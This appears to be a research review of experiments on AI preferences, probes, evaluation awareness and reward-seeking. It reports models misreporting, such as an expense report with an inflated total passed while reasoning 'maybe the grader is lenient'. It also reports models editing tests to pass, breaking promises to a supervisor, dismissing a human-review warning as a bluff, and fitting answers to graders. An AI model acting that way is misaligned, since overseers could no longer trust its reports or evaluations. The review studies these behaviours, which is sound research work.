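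A probe can do well on its training examples for the wrong reason, perhaps because the happy replies contained more exclamation marks. Researchers test it on new material and compare it with simpler explanations. These checks can greatly change the result. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained a probe to tell which of two replies a person had preferred. An early version of the paper reported 84.5% accuracy, but a later version with stricter controls reported about 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

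Researchers can also test a probe by *steering*, which means adding its direction to the model's activations while the model writes. If the direction represents happiness, the replies should sound happier.

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, used probes to test whether models' self-ratings match anything inside them. They studied eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. The researchers trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity on replies the model wrote when told to be, for example, bored or interested.

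To check the probes, the researchers first steered the model towards either end of each concept and had a separate model judge which reply expressed the concept more strongly. The judge's accuracy ranged from 63% to 97%, with a median of 82%. They then asked the model to respond in, for example, the happiest or saddest way possible, removed that instruction, and measured the probe score on the reply. In all 32 combinations of model and concept, the reply written to express more of the concept scored higher, and the difference was significant in 31.

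The ratings came from questions such as "how happy are you right now, from 0 to 9?", which the researchers asked separately after each turn and then deleted from the conversation. They read the probe during the model's previous reply and again as the model began to answer the question.

| | Probe read before the question | Probe read after the question |
|---|---|---|
| Change in rating per standard deviation of probe score, averaged over models | 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations | 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations |
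| Combinations with a significant positive link | 13 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
| Variation in ratings explained in those combinations | 2.0% | 13.6% |

The ratings were weak evidence of the model's state before it was asked. For wellbeing, interest and focus, the ratings rose over the course of a conversation while the probe scores fell. Asking for a rating shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking an unrelated question about the length of the last reply shifted them just as much.

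Steering changed the ratings in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the models seem to use these internal signals when they rate themselves. But a rating matched its own probe better than the probes for the other three concepts in only 9 combinations. For example, a model's "interest" rating might follow its wellbeing signal more closely than its interest signal.

The match before the question didn't improve with model size, though all eight models are much smaller than today's leading ones. The probes may also have measured the emotion in the text more than an inner state, as Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge. Even so, the results are a reason not to take numerical ratings at face value, including those from welfare interviews with larger models such as Claude Opus 4.7. They are also another reason to keep the question fixed in a scoring experiment, since the question's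 own effect could be mistaken for the effect of being scored.

### Internal signals of preference

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic compared emotion probe readings with the model's task preferences. It ranked 3,600 tasks using the model's pairwise choices, as it later did for Mythos 5.1, and read the probes just before the model replied to a request to do each task. Higher-ranked tasks had stronger signals for "awestruck" (a correlation of 0.50) and "amazed" (0.49), and weaker ones for "indifferent" (−0.61) and "resigned" (−0.54).

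Across four Claude models, the intensity of the emotion signals correlated with the preference ranking at 0.35 to 0.43, while their pleasantness correlated at −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic interprets this as greater engagement with preferred tasks, many of which involved hard problems or people in difficulty. If a scoring notice strengthened these signals, the model might only be treating the situation as more intense.

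Anthropic also varied how it asked the model to choose between tasks. Most versions of the question gave similar rankings, but the model's ranking of tasks by helpfulness correlated at only 0.48 with its ranking by preference. If a scoring notice moved a model's stated preferences towards its helpfulness ranking, the model might be choosing the tasks that would look better to a grader.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained a probe to predict preferences. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks and used the choices to fit a score to each task. The probe predicted these scores from the model's activations at the end of each task description. On tasks it had not seen, its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. It also did better than a similar probe given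 only another model's representation of the text, so a task's topic doesn't fully explain the probe's accuracy.

More importantly for a scoring experiment, the probe's scores changed when a prompt changed the model's choices. After prompts such as "you adore cheese", changes in the scores for the relevant tasks correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. When Gemma played an evil character, the probe scored harmful tasks above harmless ones, reversing its usual ranking, but no clear reversal occurred in Qwen.

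A model told to adore cheese may only be playing a part, and the probe might be detecting obedience to the prompt. Gilg and colleagues argue against this explanation, partly because they could steer the evil character into choosing helpful tasks, against its instructions. Their results show that a preference signal can change with circumstances, as it would have to if being scored changed the model's preferences. They don't show that the signal would stay the same if only self-presentation changed, because the probe was trained on choices that self-presentation may already have influenced.

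### Internal signals of being graded

To assess the presentation reading, researchers would also want to measure whether the model represents itself as being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this in six open-weight models with a probe built from prompts that introduced either a real user or an AI evaluator. At the best layer of each model, the probe had a better than 70% chance of ranking a random test prompt as more test-like than a random prompt from ordinary use. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of evaluation awareness. Across individual prompts, the probe's score was almost unrelated to how much awareness the model expressed, with correlations below 0.19.

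Anthropic has used a tool that translates a model's activations into short English descriptions. In automated safety tests of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed some awareness of evaluation, but in most of those turns the model didn't mention it. In one conversation, a simulated user asked the model about its consciousness. The model answered as if the questions were sincere, but the tool's descriptions of its activations included "sophisticated manipulation test". A preference survey might well produce the same mismatch. The descriptions are uncertain evidence, though, because they agreed only weakly with a separate probe for evaluation awareness.

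Some of the descriptions mention graders. The system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes an expense audit whose instructions didn't mention grading. The model noticed that it was counting one receipt twice and wrote in its visible reasoning that it would point out the overlap. At the same moment, the tool's output included "maybe the grader is lenient", and the model's final report contained the inflated total without a note. Anthropic found this case by searching transcripts that its monitors had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model, so we can't tell how common such cases are. For two similar cases in Mythos Preview, Anthropic did not test whether the hidden thoughts about a grader affected the output.

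It did test evaluation awareness more generally, by suppressing three related directions in an early version of Mythos Preview. The model then mentioned evaluation less often and cooperated somewhat more with misuse, but the effects on deception and self-preservation were limited. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes similar results for a 2025 model. Anthropic suspected that recognizing a test had made that model more mindful of its ethical principles, without any wish to fool anyone. If so, its better behaviour would have been sincere while it lasted, which is closer to a change in preferences than to a change in self-presentation.

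### Comparing the two signals

In the report-or-riddle example, a scoring notice raised the share of summaries from 62% to 81%. Suppose researchers have a probe that predicts the model's choices between tasks, and can also measure how strongly the model represents being evaluated. The two explanations then predict different results.

| With the notice in place | Preference reading | Presentation reading |
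|---|---|---|
| Preference signal for summaries over riddles | Rises with the answers | Stays the same |
| Evaluation signal | Rises | Rises |
| Answers after resetting the preference signal to its level without the notice | Fall towards 62% | Stay near 81% |
| Answers after suppressing the evaluation signal | Fall towards 62% | Fall towards 62% |

The evaluation signal should rise whether the model's preferences change or only its self-presentation does, because in both cases the model has been told that it is being scored. The signal is mainly useful for checking that the model registered the notice and wasn't already treating the situation as a test. Suppressing the signal can't distinguish the two cases either, because once the model no longer represents itself as being scored, a preference that depended on scoring should disappear along with any self-presentation. Distinguishing them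 therefore requires the preference signal.

Models process text from left to right, so the notice can affect activations at the task descriptions only if it comes before them. Reading the probe at the end of each description, rather than when the model begins to answer, makes it less likely that the probe is just detecting the upcoming answer.

A probe may respond to the wording or topic of a text rather than to the model's preferences. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, signals related to hiding emotions rose when the model wrote about "performing contentment", but the rise may reflect only the topic of the sentence. Gilg and colleagues found that their preference probe also separated true statements from false ones, so it may respond to correctness or approval in general. A scoring notice could easily make correctness more prominent without changing which task the model prefers. One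 control would be a prompt that asks for a formal, analytical answer but doesn't mention scoring. If that prompt moved the preference signal as much as the notice did, the signal would be poor evidence of a changed preference.

A probe can also predict a model's choices from a signal that the model doesn't use to make them. Gilg and colleagues moved the share of Gemma's choices for one task from about 1% to 99% by strengthening the preference signal for that task and weakening it for the other. The methods they tried had no comparable effect in Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's. A stable signal in Qwen would therefore be weak evidence that the preference was stable. Gilg and colleagues also found several independent directions that tracked preferences. If researchers reset one direction and the answers stayed at 81%, a changed preference might still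 have affected them through another.

Changing an internal signal can also have unwanted effects. When Gilg and colleagues strengthened the preference direction throughout a prompt, Gemma's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 65%. At twice that strength, 97% of its replies were incoherent. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering could make a model return empty responses. If answers to a preference survey changed after such an intervention, the model might only have become more agreeable or less able to follow the question. Steering with random vectors of the same size, as Anthropic did, helps rule out general disruption, but not side effects specific to the direction being tested.

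No one appears to have published this comparison on a preference survey. Anthropic came close when it asked models to choose between improvements to their own situation and small benefits to users. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the improvements 47% of the time when the question was neutral and 80% when an opening sentence said it came from Anthropic's model welfare team. The system card gives no probe readings for either version. The added sentence also might have suggested that the model should give more weight to its own welfare, which a plain scoring notice wouldn't do.

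Gilg and colleagues used a probe to measure a preference signal in Gemma under different prompts, but those prompts varied the model's tastes or character, not whether it was being scored. Their code and Gemma's weights are public, so adding a scoring notice would be fairly easy. It would be harder to show that the probe still measures preference with the notice added, because the model choices needed to check the probe could themselves be self-presentation.

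## What happens when the model believes the scorer wants the opposite?

A plain scoring notice doesn't tell the model what the grader hopes to see, so a model that tries to look good has to guess. An experimenter can instead tell the model in some runs that the grader favours summarizing a report, and in others that the grader favours inventing a riddle. If the model named summaries only because it expected them to score well, its answers should shift towards riddles when it is told the grader favours them. If being scored made the model prefer summaries, it should name them more often than when it isn't scored, whichever task the grader favours.

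The experiment needs both a grader who likes summaries and one who dislikes them. A model that names more summaries for the first grader might be pleasing that grader, or it might name more summaries for any grader.

### Why a sentence in the prompt may not be enough

The easiest way to run this test is to state the grader's wishes in the prompt, and models do respond to such statements. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a small experiment on partly trained versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that is now several generations old. The prompt gave an instruction about which number to output, along with a separate hint that an odd number would earn a reward. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the hint when the reward was labelled with a word like "score" or "grade". It didn't follow the hint when the label was "cost" or "loss", which reversed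 the incentive because a high value is bad.

But a model may not believe what it reads. In another version, the prompt warned that a human would review the reasoning behind any response that broke the user's instructions. The late version of the model still sometimes followed the hint, and its reasoning dismissed the warning as a bluff, saying "there is no actual human review". A model could doubt a scoring notice in the same way. If its answers then stayed the same under both graders, the experimenter couldn't tell whether it didn't care what the grader wanted or didn't believe the description of what the grader wanted.

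A model may also take the statement as a sign that someone is testing it. Højmark and colleagues added a short block to simple Python exercises, stating that a grader rewarded one coding style and that another party preferred the opposite. They then swapped the two styles. When the block was in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader's style by 19 percentage points against one rival and 40 against the other. Adding a line that labelled the task a "subtle bug", which had nothing to do with the grader's preference, changed these figures to −9 and −5, slightly against the grader. In one run, GPT-5.5 raised the possibility that the stated preference was a trap to see if it would choose grading over OpenAI.

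In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) conclude that such experiments can sometimes detect reward-seeking but are "bound to fail" as a reliable way to measure it.

### Training two copies on opposite facts

The researchers changed what the model believed before it saw the test, using *synthetic document finetuning*. This method involves writing thousands of articles, memos and transcripts that present an invented claim as common knowledge, then training the model further on them. The test can then be an ordinary programming exercise that doesn't mention the grader's wishes, so the model has less reason to suspect a trick.

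One of the invented claims concerned two ways of building a list in Python. A programmer can write a list comprehension, which fits on one line, or a for-loop, which takes several. Both give the same result. The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents in which OpenAI's automated grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. They trained another copy on documents with these tastes reversed, gave both copies the same exercises, and calculated

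grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops − rate of comprehensions when the grader wants loops and users want them.

If the two rates were 70% and 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that followed neither would have a gap near zero. For most results, the researchers calculated the gap in log-odds, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

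The documents say that users want the opposite of what the grader wants, to rule out an innocent explanation. If they described only the grader's preference, a helpful model might infer that users share it and write comprehensions for their sake. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer* and saw it in early trials, after they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents about a fictional European regulation that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the regulation, and wrote comprehensions to please them. When the documents say that the grader and another authority want opposite things, the model can't please both.

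The study set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The law served as a control, because a model has little reason to consider it when writing code. Besides comprehensions and loops, the documents covered single and double quotation marks and two ways of handling errors. About 4,600 documents for each side of a conflict described what that side rewarded. They never showed an AI acting on this information, because a model might then have simply imitated that AI.

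### How the gap changed during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, saved at different points during a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. The copies then worked through 14 kinds of programming task.

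On average across the tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was set against. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to just any authority it had read about. The growth was clear on short Python exercises but uncertain on some other tasks, including longer exercises in a realistic programming environment.

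Changing quotation marks harms nobody, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model could get the access it needed only by promising a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it then had to use that tool to finish the job. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the job while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 runs per copy.

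| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the job | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In a task where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. Anyone who tested only the late copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty would have seen it keep its promise in 91% of runs and might have concluded that the model valued honesty.

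Both sets of documents also made the early checkpoint break its promise far less often than before, regardless of whose preferences they described. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general. A preference survey would need to allow for a similar effect, because a long notice about summaries could make a model name them more often, whatever the grader wants.

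The late checkpoint might also have had a larger gap because it remembered the documents better. When asked directly, all four checkpoints recalled the grader's tastes about equally well, but later ones brought up the documents more often while working. The gap still grew when the researchers counted only runs in which the model's reasoning recalled the documents correctly. This is evidence against the memory explanation, but it rests on little data, because on ten of the tasks this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs.

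The simpler method, which puts the grader's wishes in the prompt, gave a different result. Both the early and late checkpoints favoured the grader, but the late one did not consistently favour it more. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, because the late checkpoint reasoned more about being tested. Their explanation assumes that reward-seeking increased, and the main evidence for that comes from their own document method. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which could have weakened its response to the prompt. Because the two methods disagree, at least one is misleading about the trend, so it matters whether the document method gives the right answer when researchers already know it.

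### Checks on models with known habits

Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the document method identified the right party for all three. For instance, when the grader-pleasing version chose between comprehensions and loops, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points in the grader's favor.

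The method did less well with the user-pleasing version, which leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three kinds of task. The researchers attribute this to weak training and note that the original model already leaned towards the grader. Their explanation is plausible, since the training did shift the model towards users. But it also means a small lean towards the grader isn't enough to show that a model puts graders first.

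A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained by rewarding any solution that passed the automated tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. When the models chose between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more strongly. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so the cheating models seem to have learned something broader about satisfying graders.

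A large gap is easier to interpret than a small one. The researchers had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably, so a model with no gap may be indifferent to graders or may not have learned what the documents say. They also caution that training on the documents creates a new model, which might differ from the original in other ways.

The study's main limitation is that it measured coding style and honesty, and didn't test whether a model's preferences between tasks follow the grader's. One of the 14 programming tasks asked the model to write code that filled in a 32-question survey about its own drives, such as avoiding shutdown, but the researchers analysed only the code's style and not the ratings. A model presumably cares little about which quotation marks it uses, so it can easily use the ones the grader prefers. If a model does prefer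 some tasks to others, the grader might have less influence on its answers about them.

### Following a grader without wanting reward

A model can adjust its answers to a grader without wanting a high score. Some of the best evidence about what such a model might be doing comes from Schoen and Nitishinskaya's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026. The term *metagaming* comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to decide what a character does. For a language model, it means reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario the model has been given.

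In one of their scenarios, the model privately answers a survey that will determine what it is allowed to do in a later deployment. It then has to give a copy of its answers to an "AI Safety Review Board", which will refuse the upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. The model can change its answers before handing them over. In one run, the late o3 checkpoint wrote that the board couldn't check, but that a "hidden evaluation" might compare the two sets of answers and penalize any changes. In another, it set out to choose the answers that would "maximize final reward".

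Here a model considers what a grader might want when working out what to say about itself, as the presentation reading supposes, even though the scenario names a different audience and the model has only imagined the grader. But its private answers aren't a reliable record of its real preferences either, because it may suspect that someone is grading those too. This kind of reasoning also became more common during training while the rate of misaligned actions in the scenario ended up close to where it started, so we can't assume that the reasoning determined the answers.

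Schoen and Nitishinskaya also reversed an incentive in a question-answering test. In one version, they told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in the comparison version, that scoring below it would. The model reasoned more about being evaluated as training went on, but only in the first version, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Reversing a grader's wishes could therefore change how much a model thinks about the grader, as well as which answer it gives.

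Metagaming and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model may reason at length about a grader and then ignore the grader's preferences, or even act against them. A model that has learned a grader's preferences from documents may also follow them without speculating about anything outside the scenario.

People who guess the purpose of an experiment may behave as they think the experimenter expects. Psychologists call the cues that reveal the purpose *demand characteristics*. A model could come to follow graders in a similar way, without wanting reward. Its initial training includes text about exams, reward models and safety evaluations, so when a later task resembles one of these, it can work out what the grader is probably checking. Answers based on a good guess tend to score higher, so reinforcement learning makes such guessing more common.

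The o3 run is consistent with this account. On alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI hadn't trained it on alignment tasks during that period. But a model that had learned to seek reward might have produced the same figures. Giving the model convincing evidence that nobody is grading would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the guessing depends on cues, it should fade once they are gone, whereas a model with a goal of its own might keep pursuing it or treat the evidence as a trick.

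Explaining a model's answers to a preference survey as a change in self-presentation requires only that the model fits them to what it thinks the grader wants, whether out of habit or to get a higher score.

### A survey with two opposite graders

An experimenter could adapt this design to the choice between summarizing a report (option A) and inventing a riddle (option B). The survey would have three conditions: no scoring notice, a grader who wants A, and a grader who wants B. The table uses invented percentages of answers that name A to show two patterns the experiment might produce.

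| | Pattern one | Pattern two |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 60% | 60% |
| Grader wants A | 78% | 76% |
| Grader wants B | 45% | 74% |
| Effect of the grader's wishes | 16.5 points | 1 point |
| Effect of being scored by either grader | 1.5 points | 15 points |

The last two rows come from

effect of the grader's wishes = (rate when the grader wants A − rate when the grader wants B) / 2

effect of being scored = (rate when the grader wants A + rate when the grader wants B) / 2 − rate with no notice.

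In pattern one, the two scored conditions average (78 + 45)/2 = 61.5%, so the effect of being scored is 61.5 − 60 = 1.5 points. The grader's wishes move the answers (78 − 45)/2 = 16.5 points up or down from that average. In pattern two, the average is 75%, and the wishes move the answers by only 1 point either way. The calculation assumes that both graders' wishes affect the answers equally strongly. If the model praised summaries more readily than riddles, the calculation would count some of that difference as an effect of being scored.

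We would expect pattern one if the model was fitting its answers to the grader. That fitting would also explain how a plain notice, with no stated wishes, could raise the share of summaries, because the model may have assumed that graders like practical work. The experimenter could check this by adding a condition with a plain notice and asking the model, in separate runs, what such a grader wants.

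However, the model might be sincerely deferring to the grader. It may take the grader's wish as evidence that summaries are more worthwhile, and so come to prefer them. Or it may like to give people what they ask for, in which case its answers express a real preference for being helpful, though not for summaries. An opposing authority would be useful here. The documents could include a statement that the developer wants to know the model's own preference, whatever the grader rewards. A model that only wanted to help would then have a good reason to stop following the grader.

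Pattern two fits a preference that changed because someone was scoring the model. It also fits a model that didn't believe what it was told about the grader. Such a model might assume that all graders really like practical answers, and name summaries in both conditions to please them. A third possibility is that the notice drew attention to summaries, as the documents about honesty seem to have done with honesty. A control prompt that discusses summaries and riddles without mentioning a grader would help measure that effect.

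Asking the model what the grader wants is a useful check on belief, but even a factual question about the grader can prompt self-presentation. Højmark and colleagues trained their leadership-pleasing model on documents that said which style European law favored, then asked it which style that was. It was right in only 31% of 312 replies. In 18%, it correctly recalled which styles European law and the leadership each favored, but answered with the leadership's because it was thinking about what the leadership would want it to say.

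A better check might be to include a choice that hardly matters, such as whether to alphabetize rivers or mountains, and to reverse the grader's wishes about that too. If the model follows the grader on rivers and mountains but not on summaries and riddles, it probably believes the grader has wishes, so disbelief is a less likely explanation for pattern two.

The experimenter could also take a reading from a preference probe and record which task the model picks when told that nobody will score the choice. The table shows what each explanation predicts, provided the model believes what it is told and the probe tracks preference.

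| Explanation | Option the model names | Unscored choice and probe reading |
|---|---|---|
| It presents itself to suit the stated grader | Follows the grader's wishes | Stay at their levels without a notice |
| It sincerely adopts the grader's view of the tasks | Follows the grader's wishes | Follow the grader's wishes |
| Being scored makes it prefer summaries | Moves towards A under both graders | Move towards A under both graders |
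| It disbelieves the stated wishes and suits an imagined grader | Moves towards A under both graders | Stay at their levels without a notice |

If only the probe reading moved, the model might prefer summaries just for scored work.

### How many answers the experiment needs

Suppose the experimenter wants to be able to detect a rise in the share of summaries from 60% to 70%. The usual standard is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. This means that the test would report a difference in only 5% of experiments if there were none, and would detect a real rise of this size in 80% of them. The number of answers needed in each condition is approximately

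n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.60)²

= 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01

≈ 353.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Three conditions would need about 1,060 answers in total, which a language model can generate with little compute.

That is enough to tell the two invented patterns apart. In pattern two, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two graders would run from about −4 to 8 points, well short of the 33 points in pattern one. The same number of answers isn't enough to show that the smaller effects are zero. In pattern one, the interval for the effect of being scored would run from about −5 to 8 points, so the model's preferences could also change modestly along with its self-presentation. Detecting the difference between 76% and 74% would take more than 7,000 answers per condition.

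The calculation assumes that the answers are independent. Asking the report-or-riddle question 353 times in new conversations would give a good estimate of how the model answers that question, but little evidence about its preferences between practical and playful tasks in general. A quirk of the wording or of the two tasks would affect all 353 answers in the same way, so repeating the question wouldn't average it out.

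Statisticians estimate the loss with the formula

effective number of answers = total answers / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. The 312 replies about European law came from 24 versions of the question, each asked 13 times. If ρ were 0.2 (another invented figure), they would be worth 312/3.4, or about 92 independent answers. At the same correlation, 353 answers to a single question would be worth only about 5. To get the equivalent of 353 independent answers with 13 repeats per question, the experimenter would need about 1,200 answers to some 93 different questions in each condition.

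Using the same questions in every condition cancels out differences in how popular the options were to begin with. The effect of the grader's wishes can still vary from question to question, so the experiment needs a range of tasks. Each answer should also come from a new conversation. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that a model's earlier answers influence its later ones, and that these order effects can differ between models and system prompts.

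Document training also introduces variation between trained copies. All the answers from one copy share the quirks of its training, and asking it more questions won't remove them. Højmark and colleagues repeated one training setup five times, and the final rates of comprehensions stayed between 82% and 86%. But any two of those runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully separate sets might have produced more variation. A difference of a few points between two copies could come from the training runs, so the experimenter would have to train several copies for each grader before attributing such a difference to the grader's wishes.

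## What if the model has no preference apart from the context?

The experiment with two opposite graders compares a model's scored answers with the answers it gives without a scoring notice. This treats the unscored answers as the model's starting preference, which a notice might change or cover up. On a third view, the model has no starting preference for a notice to change or cover up. Instead, it forms a new preference in each context, or plays a character that has one, and the scoring notice is part of that context.

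### The case for preferences made on the spot

Part of the argument comes from research by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic on how people choose between bets and how they price them. Suppose one bet gives a 90% chance of $10 and another a 10% chance of $90, so both are worth $9 on average. Offered bets like these, many people choose the safer one but put a higher price on the riskier one. Someone who consulted a single stored ranking would favour the same bet both times. A common explanation is that choosing draws attention to the odds while pricing draws attention to the prize. Slovic argued that people often construct a preference as they answer.

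The argument is stronger for language models. The 2022 essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer Janus, describes a model trained to predict text as a simulator of many characters, with the prompt determining which one appears. A character may love riddles even though the model that produces it has no tastes of its own. Murray Shanahan and colleagues illustrate a similar idea with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model can say it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If we rerun its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies.

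Developers train the assistant to be a particular character, but that character may be incomplete. Yazan (2026) draws on the essay *the void* to argue in *The Assistant's Ideal Self* that the assistant has a job description but no biography, lasting memory or settled account of what matters to it. When someone asks about its values, it has to construct an answer from its training data, the norms it learned in later training and the prompt.

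In the report-or-riddle example, summaries rose from 62% without the notice to 81% with it, and it was hard to tell how much of the rise came from preference and how much from self-presentation. On the third view, that question may have no correct answer, because the model never had a fixed preference that self-presentation could add to. The preference reading also allows a preference to depend on context, but the third view gives us no reason to regard the 62% as more truly the model's own preference than the 81%.

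The main reply is that some preferences persist across wordings and contexts, however the model arrives at them. People whose choices between bets change with how the question is asked still reliably prefer $20 to $10. Similarly, if nearly every prompt produces a character with the same tastes, we can predict the model's choices from those tastes without deciding whether they belong to the model or the character.

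### How much persists

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) looked for preferences in how models trade one thing for another. A model played a game in which it picked 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also had an unwelcome consequence, such as shutdown, deletion or reduced computing capacity, whose severity ranged from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, picking 2 earned the model free time. Eight models played each version 50 times at each of the 11 levels.

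If a model is weighing points against the consequence, it should pick 3 less often as the severity rises. The researchers fitted the equation

log-odds of picking 3 = β₀ + β₁ × severity,

which gives a switching point, where the model picks 3 half the time, at −β₀/β₁. With invented values of β₀ = 3 and β₁ = −0.5, the model would pick 3 in 73% of games at severity 4, 50% at severity 6 and 27% at severity 8.

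Severity had a statistically significant relationship with choices in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and version. But the researchers found meaningful coherence, either a gradual adjustment or a clear threshold, in only 5 (10.4%, although the paper's introduction gives 8.3%). They detected no trade-off in 26 combinations.

These figures support the third view less than they seem to. The prompt told the model that its goal was to maximize its points, so a model could show no trade-off just by following instructions and always picking 3. A model might also doubt that picking a number in a game would get it deleted. Mikaelson and colleagues saw unstable shifts between options in 45.8% of combinations. These shifts are better evidence, since neither obedience nor disbelief obviously explains them.

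Yazan's results look much more stable. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, chose which of two qualities a future update should improve. Each model saw all 496 pairs from a list of 32 qualities, in both orders. On average, honesty won 84.3% of its comparisons and pride won 9.7%. Yazan then varied the question in three ways and checked whether each quality's share of wins changed in each model, for a total of 384 contrasts.

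| Change to the question | Significant shifts, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Improving one quality reduces the other | 7 |
| The update is for another AI assistant, not the model itself | 16 |
| The developers should choose, not the model | 3 |

Only 26 of the 384 contrasts were significant. More than half of those came from asking about another assistant instead of the model itself, which arguably changed the question's meaning as well as its wording. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, chose pride in 17.7% of comparisons for itself and 37.1% for another assistant. Those choices needn't be inconsistent, because a modest person can want a friend to have more pride. Yazan suggests that training may have taught models that claiming pride is out of character, in which case the 17.7% would reflect self-presentation.

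The other 358 contrasts weren't necessarily stable. Each share of wins rests on only 31 pairs, and the smallest significant shift Yazan reports is 11.3 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed smaller ones. Individual answers were also much less stable than the rankings suggest. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, nearly half of the decisive choices flipped when the two options swapped places. Yazan counted these pairs as ties, which keeps the order from biasing the ranking, but it means that in many pairs the model had no preference strong enough to outweigh the effect of position.

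All the prompts included the statement "nothing is being scored". The study therefore shows that a ranking can stay the same across several rewordings in one kind of context, but not that it would stay the same if the model were told it was being scored.

The two studies covered different topics, which may explain much of the contrast. Developers deliberately train assistants to be honest and helpful, so those qualities should appear in almost any context. Mikaelson and colleagues asked mostly about the model's own fate, where the assistant's character may be less settled. Hung's results fit this pattern only in part. Models showed stable differences over human oversight, which also concerns their own situation, but not over deletion or computing power. The third view may therefore be right about only some of a model's preferences.

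### The dispute over Claude Opus 4.7

In Anthropic's April 2026 assessment, Claude Opus 4.7 rated its own circumstances at 4.49 out of 7 on average, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. That was the highest figure so far, up from 3.98 for Claude Mythos Preview and 3.00 for Claude Opus 4. Opus 4.7 was also swayed less by its interviewers. Its rating differed by 0.66 points between those who nudged it towards positive answers and those who nudged it towards negative ones, compared with 1.26 for Opus 4.6.

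In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz favors the explanation that the model recognized the evaluator and gave approved answers, largely by lying. This is a version of the presentation reading. He also considers the possibility that the model really has different preferences and experiences during an evaluation and reports them honestly, which fits the third view. He thinks many versions of this would be worse than lying.

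Part of the rise in ratings came from the model giving less weight to its own welfare and talking about users and safety instead. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic wrote that it couldn't tell whether this was healthy equanimity or a trained disposition to set its own interests aside. Anthropic's probes gave similar readings for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on questions about their circumstances, although Opus 4.7 gave the higher rating. This suggests that the report changed more than the state behind it, but the evidence is weak because the probes measured emotion concepts and a rating can rise for other reasons.

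The model's complaints also depended on how Anthropic asked. In automated interviews, its only concern was that it lacked the ability to end conversations in some of the places it was used. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* adds that the model rated this as mildly negative in 42% of the interviews that touched on it. Anthropic then held three interviews in which the model could read internal documents and a draft of the assessment, and it raised several more concerns, including the possibility of being trained to report positive feelings. The documents either made it more candid or gave it new concerns.

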